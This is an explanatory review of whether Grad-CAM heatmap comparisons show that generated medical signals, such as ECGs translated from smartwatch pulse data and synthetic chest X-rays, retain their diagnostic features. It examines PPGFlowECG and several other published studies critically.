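# Grad-CAM heatmaps as evidence that generated medical signals keep their diagnostic features

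## What is compared when heatmaps are used to check generated signals

Generative models, or generators, learn the patterns in a body of data and then produce new examples of the same kind. In medicine they produce electrocardiograms (ECGs), X-rays, retinal scans and other records, and their developers need to know whether the output still contains the signs that a doctor would use for diagnosis. One way to check is to run a classifier, a second program that predicts a diagnosis, on both real and generated examples. Researchers then draw a heatmap over each example, in which warm colours mark the parts that counted most towards the prediction. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a widely used method for drawing these heatmaps. When the heatmaps for real and generated data look alike, researchers have taken this as evidence that the generator kept the features that matter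 for diagnosis.

### Why researchers generate medical data

Real medical data are scarce and hard to share. Ibrahim, Al Khalil and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Synthetic Data Across Multiple Medical Modalities*, reviewed 249 papers on synthetic medical data. Their reasons for generating such data include privacy, restrictive sharing policies, the cost of expert labelling and the limited diversity of existing datasets. *Graph-Based ECG Synthesis with Activation-Consistency Certification and Diagnostics-Aware Morphology Curation* (2026) points out that some clinically relevant waveforms are rare or missing in ECG collections. Generators can produce the kinds of data that are lacking. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, generated about 84,000 chest X-rays, with 6,000 for every disease label. However,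 Ibrahim and colleagues call the lack of standard evaluation methods for medical images a barrier to clinical use.

Many generators start from random noise and a label. *High-Fidelity Synthetic ECG Generation via Mel-Spectrogram Informed Diffusion Training* (2025) prints a real ECG next to a synthetic "counterpart" with the same diagnostic code. The two traces share only that code, so a difference between them may be a fault of the generator or ordinary variation between patients or recordings.

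Translation instead converts a real recording of one kind into another, for example a CT scan into an MRI scan, or a pulse signal into an ECG. If researchers recorded both kinds at once, they can compare each generated signal, beat by beat, with the real one from the same patient and the same few seconds. An in-between case is the generator in *MAM-E* (2023), which can paint an artificial lesion into a real, healthy mammogram. The lesion has no real counterpart, but the researchers know exactly where it is.

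### A heartbeat on an ECG and on a smartwatch

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard recording has 12 leads, each showing the same activity from a different angle. Within a lead, every normal heartbeat repeats the same sequence of waves. The table takes typical durations from *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification* (Ayano, Schwenker and colleagues, 2022) and diagnostic signs from *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues, 2025).

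| Part of the trace | What happens in the heart | Example of a sign | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave, about 0.08 s | The atria (upper chambers) activate | No distinct P waves, irregular gaps between beats | Atrial fibrillation |
| PR interval, 0.12–0.20 s | The impulse travels to the ventricles (lower chambers) | Longer than 0.20 s | First-degree atrioventricular block |
| QRS complex, about 0.08 s | The ventricles activate | Longer than 0.12 s | Bundle branch block or another conduction delay |
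| ST segment | The ventricles are between activation and recovery | Raised in at least two neighbouring leads | Heart attack |
| T wave, about 0.16 s | The ventricles recover | Tall and peaked | High blood potassium |

These signs are different kinds of features. Atrial fibrillation shows as missing P waves and an irregular rhythm that takes several beats to see. Bundle branch block widens the QRS complex, and a heart attack can raise the ST segment, which is present in every trace, by a tenth of a millivolt.

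A photoplethysmogram (PPG) is the optical pulse signal of a smartwatch. *A Dual‐Modal Wearable PPG Smartwatch with AI‐Enhanced Correction* describes a typical sensor, in which a green light shines into the skin and a photodiode measures the light that comes back. Each heartbeat pushes more blood into the vessels, and the blood absorbs more of the light, so less reaches the photodiode. The peak of this pulse closely follows the R wave, the tall spike of the QRS complex (*Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*), so a PPG gives the time between beats.

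PPG does not record the P wave. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation*, call this a critical limitation, because doctors diagnose atrial fibrillation from absent P waves as well as from irregular beats. They also explain why converting PPG into ECG would be useful. A watch collects PPG in the background all day, while its ECG function typically records for 30 seconds and only when the wearer starts it. But a generator that translates PPG into ECG has to include or omit a P wave without any measurement of one. It can only infer the P wave from features of the pulse that tend to accompany it.

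### The classifier and its heatmap

The classifier in these comparisons is usually a convolutional neural network. *Discriminating electrocardiographic responses to His-bundle pacing using machine learning* describes such a network as layers of small templates that slide along the time axis of the ECG. Early layers respond to simple shapes, and later layers combine those responses into more complex patterns. The network in *Exploring the feasibility of real-time on-device ECG biometric classification* takes five seconds of ECG, or 2,500 samples, as input. Its first templates span 250 milliseconds, enough for a whole QRS complex. After the first stage only 78 positions remain, so each stands for about 64 milliseconds, slightly less than the length of a P wave.

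The network's final output is a number for each diagnosis, called the class score. Researchers commonly summarize how well these scores work with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, explains AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. According to the same recommendations, a change in AUROC has little direct clinical meaning.

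Grad-CAM uses the activation maps from a late convolutional layer, each of which records how strongly one template matched at each position. It computes how fast the class score would change if the values in each map changed slightly, and averages these rates into one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a row of importance values, which the software stretches to the length of the ECG and turns into colours.

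Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed the method on everyday photographs in *Grad-CAM*. Its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), worked only on networks with a particular kind of final stage, so researchers had to rebuild and retrain any other network to use it. Grad-CAM took its weights from gradients and could explain many existing networks without changing them. In the best-known demonstration, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The heatmaps had given them reason to suspect that the network was relying on gender, and they confirmed it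 by retraining. A comparison of heatmaps from real and generated signals does not include a confirming test like this unless the researchers add one.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether the maps reflect what the network computes. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs and recorded how much the network's score changed each time. The importance that Grad-CAM gave the patches correlated only weakly with these changes, with a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. CAM's correlation was lower, at 0.208.

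### One classifier or two

In a one-classifier comparison, the same trained classifier processes both the real and the generated data. *PPGFlowECG* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did this for ECGs translated from PPG. Because the classifier stays fixed, any difference between the heatmaps must come from the signals. The comparison tests only whether the generated signals affect this classifier's score in the same places as real ones, which they can do without being realistic. In *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs*, an existing classifier's heatmaps marked abnormal lung lesions in three synthetic X-rays that all the human readers had recognised as synthetic.

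In a two-classifier comparison, researchers train one classifier on real data and another on generated data, then compare their heatmaps, ideally on the same real test images. This tests what a classifier can learn from the generated data. If the generator lost the sign of a disease, a classifier trained only on its output cannot learn that sign, and its heatmaps for real patients may highlight other regions. Rehman and colleagues used this kind of comparison to argue that training on their generated X-rays leads classifiers to focus on the diseased regions.

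The weakness of this design is that the classifiers themselves differ. Two networks can learn different cues from the same data because training starts from random values, and one of them may have learned very little. Slootweg, Thach and colleagues (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, trained classifiers to predict from retinal scans whether a patient has amyloid deposits in the brain, a marker of Alzheimer's disease. On one type of scan, the heatmap highlighted blood vessels at the edge for the classifier trained on real images, and the centre for one first trained on generated images. But the classifier trained on real images had an AUROC of 0.381 on the test set for that scan type, which is worse than guessing, so its heatmap is a poor standard for comparison.

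### From matching heatmaps to preserved features

*MAM-E* spells out the reasoning that other papers leave implicit. Its hypothesis was that heatmaps should land on the painted-in lesion, "indicating that synthetic lesions have similar pixel distribution to those present in real images". To get from the heatmap to that conclusion, or to the more general one that a generator preserved diagnostic features, one has to accept four claims:

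1. The heatmap shows what the classifier used.
2. What the classifier used were real diagnostic features.
3. Where two heatmaps mark the same location, the signals have the same content there.
4. The examples on display stand for the generator's whole output.

Studies of heatmap comparisons range from experiments in which researchers planted the correct answer to trials with doctors, and each is relevant to one or more of these claims. If any of the claims is false, the heatmaps don't support the conclusion that the generated signals keep their diagnostic features, though that conclusion may still be true.

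Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it shows what the model used, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Their paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to a classifier's heatmaps. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlighting would tell them that the answer is correct, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility.

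ECG papers often conflate a heatmap's plausibility with its faithfulness. *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* (2026) shows Grad-CAM heatmaps for two traces that highlight the QRS complex and the ST segment, and takes this to confirm that its network "learns to focus on clinically relevant waveform components". A cardiologist would find these maps plausible, but nobody covered up or altered the highlighted parts to see whether the prediction changed, which is the sort of test needed to establish faithfulness.

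Even a perfectly faithful heatmap may highlight something other than a sign of disease. MathWorks' software tutorial *Investigate ECG Signal Classifications Using Grad-CAM* cautions that the highlighted features need not be the ones a physician would use to identify atrial fibrillation. The classifier may even rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label only in that data. Rehman and colleagues give hospital labels and device-specific noise in X-rays as examples. If a generator copied the hospital label but blurred the pneumonia, its X-rays could still produce matching heatmaps in a one-classifier comparison.

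A heatmap shows where a classifier responded to a signal, but not what the waveform looks like there. In *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion* (2026), the heatmaps for patients with atrial fibrillation highlighted the area around the P wave's position, which makes sense because the wave is typically missing in that condition. However, a generated trace with a faint, spurious P wave could be highlighted in the same place, and the heatmap would not show the difference. The same problem applies to the ST segment, which lies between the QRS complex and the T wave whether or not it is raised. The maps in that study were also coarser than the signal, and according to the paper, stretching them to match it may have caused some smoothing and small shifts in position.

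The claim about examples is the easiest to test and, in papers that print only one or two pairs of heatmaps, the least supported. A generator can produce thousands of signals, so someone who picks pairs by eye can probably find a good match even if the generator is mediocre. They have the most choice when signals are generated from a label, because any real trace with the same diagnosis can serve as the comparison. They have less choice with translated signals, because each has only one true partner, but they can still choose which pairs to print. Typical-looking pairs are also the least informative about rare waveforms, which are among the main reasons for generating ECGs.

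## One ECG generator and the three versions of its heatmap claim

PPGFlowECG, a generator developed by Fang and colleagues, converts a PPG pulse signal into a single-lead ECG. They tested its output in several ways, including a comparison of Grad-CAM heatmaps from one classifier. They posted three versions of their paper, on 24 September 2025, 21 January 2026 and 14 October 2026. They described the match between the heatmaps as strong in the first version and partial in the later two, but they still conclude that the generated ECGs retain features relevant to the classifier's task.

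### How PPGFlowECG turns a pulse into an ECG

The main dataset is MC-MED, collected in Stanford's emergency department. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PPG2ECG*, a paper on a competing generator, that the dataset covers 118,385 visits by 70,545 patients, with PPG and ECG recorded at the same time. The ECG is lead II, which is commonly used to monitor heart rhythm. Fang and colleagues cut the recordings into ten-second windows of 1,280 samples each.

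The generator has two stages. In the first, an encoder compresses a 1,280-sample window of PPG or ECG into a code of 160 numbers, arranged as 40 positions with four numbers each. Training pushes the encoder to produce similar codes for a PPG and an ECG from the same ten seconds, while two decoders learn to rebuild the signals from the codes.

The second stage uses rectified flow to produce an ECG code from a PPG code. During training, the software takes a code of random noise, *z*, and the code of a real ECG, *y*, and picks a random point on the straight line between them, (1 − *t*)*z* + *ty*, where *t* lies between 0 and 1. Given that point and the PPG code, a network learns to predict *y* − *z*, the direction from the noise to the ECG. To generate a new ECG, the software starts from fresh noise, follows the predicted directions for ten steps and decodes the result.

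The same pulse can produce different ECGs because each run starts from different noise. Some variation is appropriate, since a PPG doesn't determine much about the heart's electrical activity. *Uncertainty-Aware PPG-2-ECG for Enhanced Cardiovascular Diagnosis Using Diffusion Models* (Belhasin, 2025) calls the uncertainty of the conversion unavoidable. Because of that variation, a printed pair of heatmaps shows only one of the ECGs that the generator could have made from the same pulse.

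### From "strong" to "partial" correspondence

The classifier predicts six diagnoses, each identified by its International Classification of Diseases (ICD) code. For the heatmap study, Fang and colleagues ran the same classifier on real and generated ECGs and printed a real trace above a generated one, each coloured by Grad-CAM. The first version showed atrial fibrillation and flutter (I48) and atherosclerosis (I70) in the main text and the other four in an appendix. Fang and colleagues reported "strong correspondence" between the maps and called them "compelling visual evidence".

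In January 2026 they changed this to "partial correspondence" and acknowledged discrepancies. The October version keeps that wording, and the heatmap figure in its main text shows only atherosclerosis. The conclusion is also cautious. It says the results "suggest" that the generated ECGs retain features "used by the downstream classifier", which is a narrower claim than that they retain the signs a cardiologist would look for. However, Fang and colleagues introduce the analysis as a check on "diagnostically relevant waveform regions", so a reader could easily take the conclusion to be about those regions.

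It is hard to tell how much the discrepancies matter. In the latest version, Fang and colleagues do not describe where the maps differ, score their similarity, or say how many pairs they compared and how they chose the one shown. They also did not set a level of agreement below which they would have concluded that the features were lost. They have now drawn the same conclusion from a strong match and a partial one, and it is unclear what sort of match would have counted against it.

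The heatmaps are a small part of the paper, though. Fang and colleagues also measured waveform errors on four datasets, tested disease detection on two of them and asked five cardiologists to examine the output. These tests help show how strong the heatmaps are as evidence.

### A heatmap for a disease without an ECG sign

Atherosclerosis is a build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. The code I70 covers the aorta and the arteries of the legs and kidneys, among others, while disease of the heart's own arteries usually falls under I25. Narrowed leg arteries produce no accepted sign in a ten-second lead II recording. A classifier may still do better than chance, because people with atherosclerosis tend to be older and often have other heart conditions that do affect the ECG.

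This makes I70 (atherosclerosis) an awkward choice for the only heatmap figure in the main text. With atrial fibrillation, a cardiologist can check whether the map covers the places where P waves should be, but atherosclerosis has no corresponding part of the ECG to check. If the maps for the real and generated ECGs both highlight the T wave, for example, the classifier may be responding to T waves in both, but nobody can say whether the T wave is a diagnostic feature of atherosclerosis.

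The classifier is also not very good at recognising atherosclerosis. The table gives the AUROCs that Fang and colleagues report for three kinds of input: the original PPG, which they analysed with the existing model PaPaGei, ECGs from PPGFlowECG, and ECGs from a plain rectified-flow generator without the shared encoder.

| ICD code | Diagnosis | PPG | PPGFlowECG | Plain rectified flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
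| I48 | Atrial fibrillation and flutter | 0.610 | 0.708 | 0.499 |
| I71 | Aortic aneurysm and dissection | 0.573 | 0.626 | 0.502 |
| I70 | Atherosclerosis | 0.551 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| I44 | Atrioventricular and left bundle branch block | 0.589 | 0.619 | 0.496 |
| I25 | Chronic ischaemic heart disease | 0.557 | 0.608 | 0.497 |
| I50 | Heart failure | 0.554 | 0.604 | 0.497 |
| Average | | 0.572 | 0.631 | 0.499 |

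With an AUROC of 0.622, the classifier scores a patient without the I70 code above a patient with it about 38% of the time. Grad-CAM can still produce a heatmap, because it can compute gradients however inaccurate the score is. It would also produce heatmaps for the plain rectified-flow ECGs, on which the classifier does no better than chance. If those heatmaps looked just as similar to the ones for real ECGs, the match for PPGFlowECG would mean very little, but Fang and colleagues do not show them.

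### What the classification scores add

The AUROCs are better evidence than the heatmaps that the generated ECGs kept some information about the diseases. They summarize many patients and could have been at chance level, as they were for plain rectified flow. PPGFlowECG had the highest AUROC of the six generators tested for four of the six codes. A diffusion model did slightly better on conduction block (0.625), and CardioGAN did better on aortic disease (0.657).

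Fang and colleagues give no AUROC for the classifier on the real ECGs, so we cannot tell from the scores how much of what the classifier needs was lost in generation. If the classifier reached 0.65 for atherosclerosis on real recordings, the published 0.622 would mean that the generated ECGs keep about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. If it reached 0.85, they would keep only about a third.

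Low scores may not be entirely due to the generator. Wang and colleagues point out that the labels in MC-MED are codes for the whole hospital visit, and that nobody assigned them by reading the ECG window. Atrial fibrillation can come and go, so a patient with that code may have a normal rhythm during the ten seconds given to the classifier, and even a perfect copy of the real ECG would then look like a mistake.

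Fang and colleagues also do not specify the classifier's training data. They write that they evaluated all methods with the same classifier, a convolutional network called Net-1D. This could mean a single network trained on real ECGs, in which case the AUROCs show whether the generated ECGs contain patterns that the network learned from real ones. It could also mean that they trained a new copy of Net-1D on each generator's output. The AUROCs would then show what a network can learn from generated ECGs, and the heatmap for the real trace might come from a network trained only on generated ECGs.

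The average improved from 0.572 with PPG to 0.631 with the generated ECG, but PPGFlowECG makes each ECG from only the pulse and random noise, so the ECG cannot contain more information about the patient than the pulse did. The score may have improved because the conversion put that information into a form that is easier to classify, or because PaPaGei made poor use of it. Either would be useful to know for screening, but neither would mean that the generator had recovered electrical details that the pulse lacks.

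Fang and colleagues also removed components of the generator to see which mattered. The average AUROC fell from 0.631 to 0.615 without the flow stage, to 0.589 without the shared encoder, and to 0.531 without either. So most of the gain comes from the encoder, which gives PPG and ECG similar codes. These weaker variants would have made a good test of the heatmaps, since heatmap agreement should fall with the AUROC if it tracks preserved information.

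### A rival team's measurements of the waveforms

Wang and colleagues used PPGFlowECG as a baseline for their own generator, PPG2ECG. They ran PPGFlowECG on the same dataset and compared its output directly with the real ECGs. The correlation between its traces and the real ones was 0.005, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. In three example windows, the beats from PPGFlowECG and the other baselines were recognisable, but their peaks often didn't line up with the real ones.

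This low correlation may be less serious than it sounds, because the spike of the QRS complex is so narrow that a generated ECG with flawless waves would correlate poorly with the real one if every beat came a tenth of a second late. That constant delay would not change the diagnosis. Heart rate can also be accurate when individual beats are out of place, and Fang and colleagues report an average error of only 1.8 beats per minute.

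The errors in the intervals within each beat are more worrying because a shift in time does not explain them. Wang and colleagues used software to find the start and end of each wave, then compared the measurements for real and generated ECGs. For PPGFlowECG, the PR interval was off by 69 milliseconds on average. The normal range is 80 milliseconds wide, so an error of this size could easily make a normal interval look like a first-degree block or hide a real one. The width of the QRS complex was off by 48 milliseconds on average, which is more than the gap of about 40 milliseconds between a typical complex and one wide enough to suggest a conduction delay.

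These measurements have limits. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their copy of PPGFlowECG may not have worked as well as the original. They report an average waveform error of 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 in Fang and colleagues' latest version. Software can also misplace the edges of small waves. But PPG2ECG, which its developers had a strong incentive to tune well, still had average errors of 60 milliseconds for the PR interval and 39 for the QRS complex. At least part of the difficulty seems to come from the task itself, and it affects the features that define the conduction blocks in code I44.

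Heatmaps might not reveal such errors. If the beats in the two traces fall at different times, the maps don't line up, and a viewer has to compare them wave by wave. A warm patch over the QRS complex in both traces would then look like agreement, even if one complex were 48 milliseconds wider than the other.

The classification scores do not closely follow the accuracy of the waveforms either. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, PPG2ECG matched the real ECGs much better than PPGFlowECG did (correlation 0.19 versus 0.005). Yet the average AUROC on its ECGs was 0.633, almost identical to the 0.631 that Fang and colleagues report for PPGFlowECG. Another generator, RDDM, had smaller errors than PPGFlowECG in P-wave and QRS widths, but its average AUROC in Fang and colleagues' table was only 0.555. These comparisons are rough because the two teams processed the data differently, but they suggest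 that the classifiers may be relying on features such as heart rate or the regularity of the beats rather than the wave measurements a cardiologist would make.

### What the cardiologists could tell

Fang and colleagues asked five cardiologists to tell real ECGs from generated ones. The first version of the paper describes tests on 50 signals, while the latest uses 100 each for this study and the one on diagnosis. In the latest version, the cardiologists saw 50 real and 50 generated ECGs, drawn from 50 cases spread across the six diagnoses. Most scored close to 50%, and one reached 65%.

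With 100 signals, each cardiologist's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so someone with a slight ability to spot the generated ECGs could appear to be guessing. More importantly, the test measures only realism, because the cardiologists did not have to decide whether the generated ECG showed the right disease. A generator that turned a patient's atrial fibrillation into a convincing normal rhythm would have done well.

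The second study comes closer to answering that question. The same cardiologists looked for atrial fibrillation in 100 segments, half of which contained it. They read the PPG alone, the PPG with the real ECG, and the PPG with a generated ECG.

| What the cardiologists saw | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPG only | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| PPG and real ECG | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
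| PPG and generated ECG | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Sensitivity is the share of atrial fibrillation segments they recognised, and specificity is the share of other segments they ruled out. With the generated ECG, they recognised far more of the atrial fibrillation segments than with the PPG alone, and slightly more than with the real ECG. They also raised false alarms in 12% of the segments without atrial fibrillation when using the generated ECG, compared with 7% when using the real one.

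The accuracy column is hard to interpret because the cardiologists could skip segments, and Fang and colleagues counted only the segments the cardiologists judged. If each cardiologist had judged equal numbers of segments with and without atrial fibrillation, accuracy would be halfway between sensitivity and specificity. That would be 0.90 for the generated ECGs and about 0.77 for PPG alone, but the reported accuracies are 0.87 and 0.81. Unless sensitivity and specificity include the skipped segments, the cardiologists must have skipped more segments of one kind than the other. Without the number of skips, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better readings and how much from a different selection of segments.

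Automatic detection of atrial fibrillation gave a similarly encouraging result. On a separate dataset, MIMIC-AFib, a classifier reached an accuracy of 0.82 on ECGs from PPGFlowECG, and 0.77 when the generator had trained only on MC-MED. The best of the other generators reached 0.71. That score may be easy to reach, since a program that labelled every recording as atrial fibrillation would have an accuracy of 0.70 if 70% of the recordings had it. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, would be 0.82. RDDM scored exactly 0.70 and 0.82. PPGFlowECG's accuracy of 0.82 and F1 score of 0.87 do not fit that pattern, so its ECGs do seem to help separate the two groups.

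However, a pulse signal is more informative about atrial fibrillation than about any other diagnosis, because a generator can copy the irregular rhythm from the PPG by placing the QRS complexes at the right intervals. The cardiologists and the classifier could both have relied on that irregularity, so their results do not show whether PPGFlowECG also leaves out the P waves when it should.

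## Other published comparisons of heatmaps on real and generated data

Researchers have also compared heatmaps on real and generated chest X-rays, dental X-rays, retinal scans, images of polyps and ultrasonic scans of aircraft materials. Most judged the heatmaps by eye from a few examples, as Fang and colleagues did with PPGFlowECG. Two teams also calculated scores, and one of them found that its first impression had been partly wrong.

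### One classifier on real and generated X-rays

Pandey, Paliwal and colleagues (2022), in *Cyclic Generative Adversarial Networks With Congruent Image—Report Generation*, built a system in which one network writes a radiology report from a chest X-ray and another produces a new X-ray from that report. They reasoned that if the new X-ray resembles the original, the report must have captured what was important. They used 3,793 frontal X-rays with reports from Indiana University, 80% of them for training.

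Pandey and colleagues ran the real and generated X-rays through CheXNet, an existing convolutional network that labels chest diseases. On average, the two X-rays in a pair shared 1.84 of their two highest-ranked labels. As a control, they randomised the weights of the network that writes the reports, and the overlap fell to 0.90. So X-rays made from meaningless reports still shared almost half of their top labels with the originals, perhaps because CheXNet ranks the same few labels highly for many patients. With reports from R2Gen, a working system by another team, the overlap was only 0.64. Since this is lower than the overlap with the randomised network, the overlap must depend on more than how well the reports describe the patient.

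The heatmaps cover two pairs of real and generated X-rays. In one pair, CheXNet's top label for both images was fibrosis (scarring of the lung), and the heatmaps highlighted an area that Pandey and colleagues describe as showing a nodule. But the area was in opposite lungs in the two images. They call the highlighted regions the same "except for the flip" and conclude that their system captured the abnormalities "with great detail". For the other pair, they report only that two of the top three labels agreed.

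The generated X-ray shows the nodule in the opposite lung from the original. This is a serious error, because a doctor planning a biopsy has to know which lung to sample. The report may not have mentioned the side, so the second network had no information about where to place the nodule. Or the report may have named the correct lung, and the network failed to use that information.

The label could not have revealed this error, because fibrosis can occur in either lung. Developers even train some classifiers to disregard the side. Rehman and colleagues, for example, flipped some of their training X-rays horizontally to add variety. The heatmap revealed the error because it shows location. The comparison had therefore detected a failure of the generator, but Pandey and colleagues counted the result as a success.

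In *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs*, six radiologists tried to tell real X-rays from generated ones. They saw 100 of each in a test that included abnormal X-rays. Their average accuracy was 67%, although two reached about 90%. All six recognised as generated the three generated X-rays in which the classifier's heatmaps marked lung lesions. The paper presents these heatmaps as a good result because they highlighted lesions "as opposed to artificial regions".

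However, the classifier had been trained to separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones, so it was unlikely to respond to signs of forgery. The paper mentions that some generated X-rays had breaks in lines that should be continuous, such as the edges of ribs and blood vessels, and that these breaks were more pronounced in the abnormal images. A radiologist can reject an image because of a broken rib line even though the classifier responds only to the lesion next to it. The paper also states that the network "was unable to distinguish between synthetic and real images", although it had not been trained to do so.

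The heatmap figure contains only generated X-rays, so it is also hard to judge whether the lesions look like real ones. Including real lesions with their heatmaps would have allowed a comparison.

Hernandez-Cruz, Cato and Favela (2021), in *Neural Style Transfer as Data Augmentation for Improving COVID-19 Diagnosis Classification*, made 100 images by altering X-rays of healthy people to look like those of COVID-19 patients. They printed Grad-CAM heatmaps for three of these images and judged them similar to the heatmaps of real COVID-19 cases, of which they printed one. The heatmap of the real COVID-19 case had more red areas than an example from a pneumonia case, and an example from a healthy person had none.

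Having several red areas is a loose standard of similarity, since the areas can be anywhere. Each generated image began as a particular person's healthy X-ray, but Hernandez-Cruz and colleagues did not include heatmaps of the same X-ray before and after the conversion. Those would have been more informative because they would have shown whether the generator had added the highlighted areas.

They also tested ten networks but did not say which one produced the heatmaps. If that network had been trained on the generated images, it had learned to call them COVID-19, so it would not be surprising for a generated image's heatmap to resemble a real case's.

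The classification results are also inconclusive. Hernandez-Cruz and colleagues report that adding 90 generated images raised the F1 score of one network, SqueezeNet, from 0.65 to 0.86. But they also added 90 real X-rays of healthy people and 90 of pneumonia patients to keep the three groups equal in size, and those 180 real images could account for much of the gain. The generator trained on 219 COVID-19 X-rays, the same number that the classifiers used in total for training, validation and testing. The test X-rays therefore seem to have influenced the generated images.

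### Separate classifiers for real and generated data

Engineers face a similar shortage of examples when they look for defects in aircraft parts, because modern factories produce few defects. In *GANs and alternative methods of synthetic noise generation for domain adaption*, McKnight, Pierce and colleagues (2023) studied ultrasonic scans of carbon-fibre panels. They drilled holes into the panels to imitate defects, and simulated scans of the same holes with physics software. The simulated scans lacked the background noise of real ones, so they tried four ways of adding it, one of which used a generative network.

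They trained 100 networks on each kind of data and tested them on real scans. The table shows the average results.

| Training data for the defects | F1 score | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 0.887 | 83% |
| Simulation converted by a generative network | 0.843 | 80% |
| Simulation with noise modelled on raw signals | 0.738 | 60% |
| Simulation with noise from real scans | 0.688 | 55% |
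| Simulation with noise modelled on finished images | 0.629 | 48% |
| Simulation without added noise | 0.394 | 25% |

McKnight and colleagues then picked one network at random for each dataset and drew heatmaps for a real scan with a defect. Every map highlighted the defect. They took this to indicate that networks trained on synthetic data learn features similar to those learned from real data.

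The table gives good reason to doubt that. Even among the networks trained with added noise, the share of defects found ranged from 48% to 80%, yet the heatmaps all looked right. If the networks had learned the same features, they should have found similar numbers of defects. The heatmaps may all have looked right because a drilled hole is a bright spot on a fairly plain background, with little else to mark. A network could respond to strong echoes and miss weak ones, and its heatmap for a scan with a strong echo would still look right.

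McKnight and colleagues add another uncertainty by using Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation for finer detail. Guided Backpropagation can produce similar pictures even after a network's weights are randomised. Choosing the networks at random was a sensible precaution against picking flattering ones, but a single network cannot represent 100 when, as they note, results varied between training runs.

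Slootweg and colleagues, who predicted amyloid deposits in the brain from retinal scans, found much less agreement. For each of four types of scan, they compared three classifiers, one trained on real images, one on generated images, and one on generated images and then real ones. They printed heatmaps for four images for each scan type, one real and one generated for patients with amyloid, and one real and one generated for patients without it.

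The classifiers often highlighted different places. On autofluorescence photographs of the back of the eye, the classifier trained on real images responded to small areas at the far edge, while the one trained on both real and generated images responded to the areas around the optic nerve and the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. For cross-sections of the macula, the central part of the retina, Slootweg and colleagues found no sign in the heatmaps that the classifiers had learned clinically related features.

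One of these cross-sections shows how a heatmap can expose a fault in a generator. The classifier trained on real scans responded to an artefact that the generator had introduced into the image. The classifier trained on generated scans hardly responded to it, perhaps because it had encountered similar artefacts in training and learned to ignore them. If Slootweg and colleagues had used only that classifier, the heatmap would have shown little sign of the artefact.

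Their abstract is more positive than these details, stating that the heatmaps highlighted relevant regions that correlate with Alzheimer's disease. This standard is easy to meet because researchers have linked so much of the retina to the disease. Slootweg and colleagues cite meta-analyses that link the disease to the vessel-free zone at the centre of the retina, and earlier studies whose heatmaps highlighted the main blood vessels and their small branches. A heatmap of the centre and a heatmap of the vessels can therefore both count as relevant, even if they highlight entirely different areas.

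The colours in these heatmaps are also easy to misread. The classifiers calculated the probability that a patient had no amyloid, so the warm areas made a negative result more likely and are not signs of disease. Five of the twelve classifiers, including the one with an AUROC of 0.381, scored below 0.5 on the test images, although some of those low scores may be due to chance because each test set had only 44 to 58 eyes.

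*Diverse image generation with diffusion models and cross class label learning* (2026) reports a partly negative result for images of polyps. The researchers judged from the heatmaps that a classifier learned the features of polyps better when its training data included a more diverse set of generated images. But the classifier became worse at identifying those features as they added more generated images. They suggest that generated images may contain noise and "can not exactly replicate real image characteristics". A comparison using only the most favourable amount of generated data would have missed this decline.

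### Overlap scores without a known reference

Rehman and colleagues argue that training on generated X-rays improves a classifier's focus on disease, so they are not looking for agreement between the heatmaps. In their main example, the heatmap for the classifier trained on real X-rays highlighted the shoulder and a pacemaker in a patient whose disease was in the middle of the chest. They believe the classifier was using the shoulder to recognise demographic information, but a heatmap cannot show what information the classifier got from it.

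They also scored the heatmaps with the Dice coefficient, which ranges from 0 for no overlap between two regions to 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.88 for a classifier trained on generated X-rays and 0.85 for the same type of classifier trained on real ones. Intersection over union, the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.78 and 0.75, respectively.

The meaning of these scores depends on which areas the heatmaps had to overlap. The main text calls them "reference areas" but does not explain who drew them or how. They cannot have come from the labels in CheXpert, the generator's training dataset, because Rehman and colleagues describe those labels as tables of diseases and patient details. The scores would be meaningful if radiologists outlined the areas, but if the areas came from another set of heatmaps, the scores would show only that two computer-generated maps resemble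 each other.

Another of their measures makes hand-drawn outlines seem less likely to have been the reference. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares two pictures pixel by pixel, was 36.5 decibels for the classifier trained on generated X-rays. If they calculated it in the usual way, the heatmaps differed from the reference by only about 1.5% of the full brightness range. Such a close match would be easier to explain if the reference was also a heatmap, because heatmaps are smooth and outlines have sharp edges.

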